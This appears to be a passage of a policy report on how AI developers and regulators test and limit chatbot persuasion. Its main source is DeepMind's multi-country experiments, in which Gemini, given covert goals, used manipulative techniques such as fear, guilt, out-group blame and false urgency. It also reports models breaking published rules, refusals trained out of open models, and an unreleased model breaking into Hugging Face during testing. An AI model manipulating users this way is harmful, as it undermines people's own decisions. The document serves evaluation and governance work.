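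In its tests for weapons and hacking, OpenAI deals with that last problem by using a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. This approach would also suit persuasion. A developer could measure how persuasive the model is using a version without refusals, and how often it complies with requests to persuade using the version planned for release. Either result alone can be falsely reassuring.

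### Google DeepMind's experiments in three countries

In 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Akbulut and colleagues explain the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, and add new ones. Their study had 10,101 participants and consisted of nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

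In the policy experiments, participants gave their view of a proposal and could later sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

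About a third of the participants read cards that favored one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a covert goal. Gemini had instructions not to deceive half of these people or make things up when talking with them, and to use particular manipulative techniques on the other half.

The percentages in the table are calculated from the study's counts. The rows on changing sides include only people who started on the other side.

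| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and manipulative techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated from a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
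| Health: gave up a bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, Gemini changed more people's opinions than the cards did, with or without the manipulative instructions. It also persuaded more people to sign petitions and stake their bonuses. The small difference in donations could be due to chance. Behavior changed less than opinion throughout, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments that measure only opinion.

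On health, by contrast, Gemini clearly beat the cards only at getting people to switch, and only when it was instructed to manipulate. The version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening the views of people who already leaned towards its position (50% compared with 58%). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on medical topics may have made it stiff and repetitive. Participants who discussed supplements with this version rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 among those who discussed policy. The health cards were also harder to beat because they looked like reviews from other users.

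A developer that tested only for political persuasion would therefore have learned little about how persuasive Gemini was when giving financial advice, where its advantage over the cards was largest. Developers of general-purpose chatbots need to test persuasion on several topics.

Results from one country may not apply to another. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. For example, participants in India were more willing to act on policy and health questions, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. But these comparisons pool people from different conditions, so they show that the populations responded differently overall, not that the AI was more effective in one country than another.

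### More manipulation without more persuasion

For the policy experiments, DeepMind also measured how often Gemini used manipulative techniques. A second model checked every reply for eight of them: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, blaming an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the person, casting doubt on the person's perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency.

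Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the covert goal. The difference in persuasion was small, with 49% of people changing sides in the first group and 46% in the second. A rough 95% interval for that difference runs from about 3 points in favor of the less manipulative version to 9 or 10 points in favor of the more manipulative one, so the extra manipulation may have had little or no effect on persuasion, or may have increased it moderately.

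One explanation is that some techniques work and others backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of relationships they tested.

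The finding that propensity does not predict efficacy also comes only from the conversations about policy, because nobody counted the manipulative techniques used in those about finance and health. In these two subjects, instructing the model to manipulate often made it more persuasive. The share of people whose financial preference strengthened rose from 42% to 49%, and the instruction had clear effects on both measures of belief in the health conversations. Manipulation may work better when people have no political loyalties to defend, but confirming that would require counting the techniques in the finance and health conversations.

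The counts themselves depend on the model that did the marking. If it catches a share h of manipulative replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the rate it reports is:

reported rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

The marking model caught about 94% of clearly manipulative replies. If it also flagged 5% of harmless ones, the reported rates of 30.3% and 8.8% would correspond to true rates of about 28% and 4%. The gap between the two versions would remain, but about half of the milder version's flagged replies would be false alarms.

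On a harder set of examples, chosen to include borderline cases, the marking model agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts in manipulation agreed slightly more with the model than with laypeople, but their agreement with the model was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule limiting how often a chatbot may manipulate people would face the same difficulty, because the people enforcing it would often disagree about what counts as manipulation.

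### How OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do when a model has them. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion. OpenAI reported its results in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. One test compared a model's replies with those people had written on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Such a comparison can show that a model argues as well as the forum's users, but it provides little evidence of how the model affects people who did not ask to be challenged.

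OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, dropped persuasion. The new version tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability in a way that closely tracks that harm.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
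- Tools available in 2021 could not have produced the same outcome at the same scale and cost, or for the same kind of attacker.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly reverse it.

Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit, citing its definition of severe harm, but it did not go through the criteria one by one.

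Persuasion probably fails some of the framework's requirements. Researchers can measure a shift in opinion, but not how closely it tracks damage to a society. Distrust that builds up over years is not immediate, although a false story just before an election may do its damage before anyone can correct it. The requirement for something new is easier to meet, because the framework counts a large drop in cost as new, and Goldstein and colleagues argue that models cause such a drop for propaganda.

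OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion follows largely from its definition of severity, which suits disasters that cause deaths or financial losses. An election decided by covert persuasion might cause neither, yet many people would consider it a grave harm. The exclusion therefore does not show that persuasive models are safe.

OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through rules of conduct for its models, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". That is partly right, since one company cannot protect people from another company's model. But Costello and colleagues cut GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half with a single instruction, so a developer can do a good deal to reduce the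 risk from its own chatbot.

The main objection to the change is that these measures are designed to catch misuse, whereas under the old framework OpenAI also tested the model itself. A ban on campaigning would not reveal that an ordinary update had made a chatbot more persuasive to all its users. This happened with GPT-4o in March 2025, the month before OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasive abilities, but it no longer has to measure them with every major release, as it must for the abilities it tracks.

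### A partial return in 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to two events, neither of which involved persuasion. OpenAI's Astra model had neared the company's critical level for hacking, and an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the framework announced in April 2025.

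The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for the three risk categories it tracks, which are hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. It mentioned no leader for persuasion.

The framework OpenAI designed for its own decisions still excludes persuasion, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a key risk category, alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI wrote the latter to meet the requirements of laws on advanced AI, including a California statute, and uses it as its public summary under the European code.

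Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable way for a model to cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the earlier one of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars, but it still fits manipulation badly. It could cover a chatbot that talked a crowd into violence, but not one that slightly misinformed 50 million voters, because that would involve no single incident and no property damage.

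In 2024, Anthropic published research on how persuasive its models were. It also relies heavily on a written statement of principles for its model Claude, which it calls a constitution. Such principles govern a model's propensity, or how it tends to behave. They do not set a level of persuasive ability at which a company would delay a release, which is the purpose of Google DeepMind's threshold.

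### What European rules require

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that talked a sick person out of treatment could well meet that condition. A chatbot that shifted the opinions of a million voters by two points each is harder to classify, because no individual voter was harmed much.

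Developers that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* agree to analyze at least four systemic risks without waiting for harm to occur. One is harmful manipulation. The others are hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories decide whether each risk is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and reassess it until it is. According to the European Commission's page on the code, the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

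The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must still meet the Act's legal duties in some other way, and the Commission can now enforce those duties on these developers. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but the *Code of Practice* states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Enforcement will be harder for manipulation than for most of the other risks. Each signatory decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, so the Commission would have to show that a company had judged badly. It could ask experts whether a model would usefully help a terrorist build biological weapons, but there is no comparable standard for how much persuasion is too much. The Code may be most useful for making companies test for manipulation at all, including one that had stopped tracking persuasion.

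### Whether the restraints work

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists a rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. It is a platform rule, which outranks instructions from business customers and users, so a campaign cannot override it with a system prompt. Such rules restrain a model only as far as it follows them.

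Models break their developers' published rules fairly often. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models for compliance with these rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse at avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time. In the main comparison, a company's own model both answered the questions and judged the answers, so the test could have missed violations where the model misapplied a rule the same way both times.

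Newer models have not solved the problem. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it made human agency, meaning helping people reach their own decisions, one of five core values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the document. GPT-5.2 resisted promoting conspiracy theories in an experiment where competing models complied, which shows that strong refusals are possible but not yet normal.

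Instructions against deceiving people do not fully prevent manipulation either. Gemini had such instructions in DeepMind's milder condition, but the marking model still flagged a manipulative technique in 8.8% of its replies. A model can frighten someone with an accurate statistic without breaking a rule about truth, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, could be missed for the same reason.

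Usage rules have a different weakness, because enforcing them requires a company to know who its customers are and what they want. A lobbying firm can ask for ten articles about a new tax without mentioning its client. A ban on political campaigning probably stops a large campaign that has a reputation to protect and lawyers to advise it, but it is much less likely to stop a covert operation that already hides its identity.

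OpenAI can remove such an operation's accounts once it notices them, but it cannot take back published text. The Iranian fake journalists had already placed their articles in real publications. The operators can also open new accounts or move to another company's model.

Labels and provenance records are meant to help readers tell where content came from. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops a standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* says the company has endorsed a second European code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. Such a record can help show that a photograph came from a particular camera, which makes it harder for a guilty politician to call it fake. It does little for text, because anyone can copy a paragraph from a chatbot and paste it into a post without the record.

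A label might not make text less persuasive even if people saw it, judging by the labeling experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. Labels could still help against false impressions of consensus, since a reader who knew that one operator had generated 20 posts would not count them as 20 opinions, but the operators have no reason to label their posts.

### The limit set by open models

All these measures depend on the company controlling access to its model. Of the 18 models in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, 13 were available for anyone to download. If most of the 18 were in the yellow zone for persuasion, at least five of those were downloadable, because only five of the 18 were not. The lab says models in the yellow zone need a controlled release, but a developer cannot control a model that is already on thousands of computers.

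Developers of open models can train them to refuse harmful requests, which stops casual users. But people with the right skills can train the refusals away, and anyone willing to search can find a copy in which someone else has done so.

Competition may weaken restraint at the larger companies too. For the risks it tracks, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, show that it would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. For persuasion, rivals' models without strong safeguards are already available, and no similar conditions limit how far a company may relax its own safeguards in response.

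Restraints on commercial chatbots are least effective against covert operations, but they are still worth having because they are most effective where a mistake or a deliberate slant would reach the most people.

### Whether a test on individuals can set a limit for society

A threshold for weapons can refer to the model alone, since one person with the right instructions could cause a disaster. The effect of persuasion on a society also depends on reach, as in the earlier formula for the average shift, s × k × r (immediate shift × share that lasts × share of people reached). A regulator that wanted to keep this average below some limit L would have to require:

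s < L / (k × r)

Suppose the limit is 0.1 points on a 100-point scale and a third of any shift lasts. A campaign chatbot that reaches 2% of people could then move each of them by up to 15 points without exceeding the limit, while an assistant that reaches 40% could move them by only 0.75. The same model could be acceptable in one product and far over the limit in another, so a threshold for the model alone would be either too strict for the chatbot or too lax for the assistant.

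The smaller effect is also much harder to detect. For an experiment with two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, each group needs about:

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / d)²

With a standard deviation of 25 points, a test needs about 44 people per group to detect a shift of 15 points, and more than 17,000 to detect a shift of 0.75 points. Asking people's opinions beforehand would reduce both numbers, but the second would still be about 400 times the first. Ordinary tests are therefore good at detecting a model that argues forcefully, but they often miss a slight slant in an assistant that everyone uses.

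Tests on individuals are still useful for comparisons. They can show that an update has made a chatbot more persuasive or less accurate, or that the chatbot manipulates people more when discussing money than when discussing politics. A developer could investigate a large change before release, even without knowing how much harm it would do to a country.

A limit meant to protect society would have to apply to the service. It would also need information that a laboratory cannot supply, such as how many people ask an assistant about politics and how often they come back. The company that runs the assistant could collect these figures and a regulator could ask for them, but nobody can count conversations with a downloaded model.

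DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that their experiments cover conversations between one person and one chatbot, and only partly address the manipulation of groups. They also did not test models as tools for writing propaganda. Even such a test would miss false impressions of consensus if it measured only readers' own opinions. To detect such impressions, researchers would have to ask people what they think others believe, before and after showing them a set of posts.
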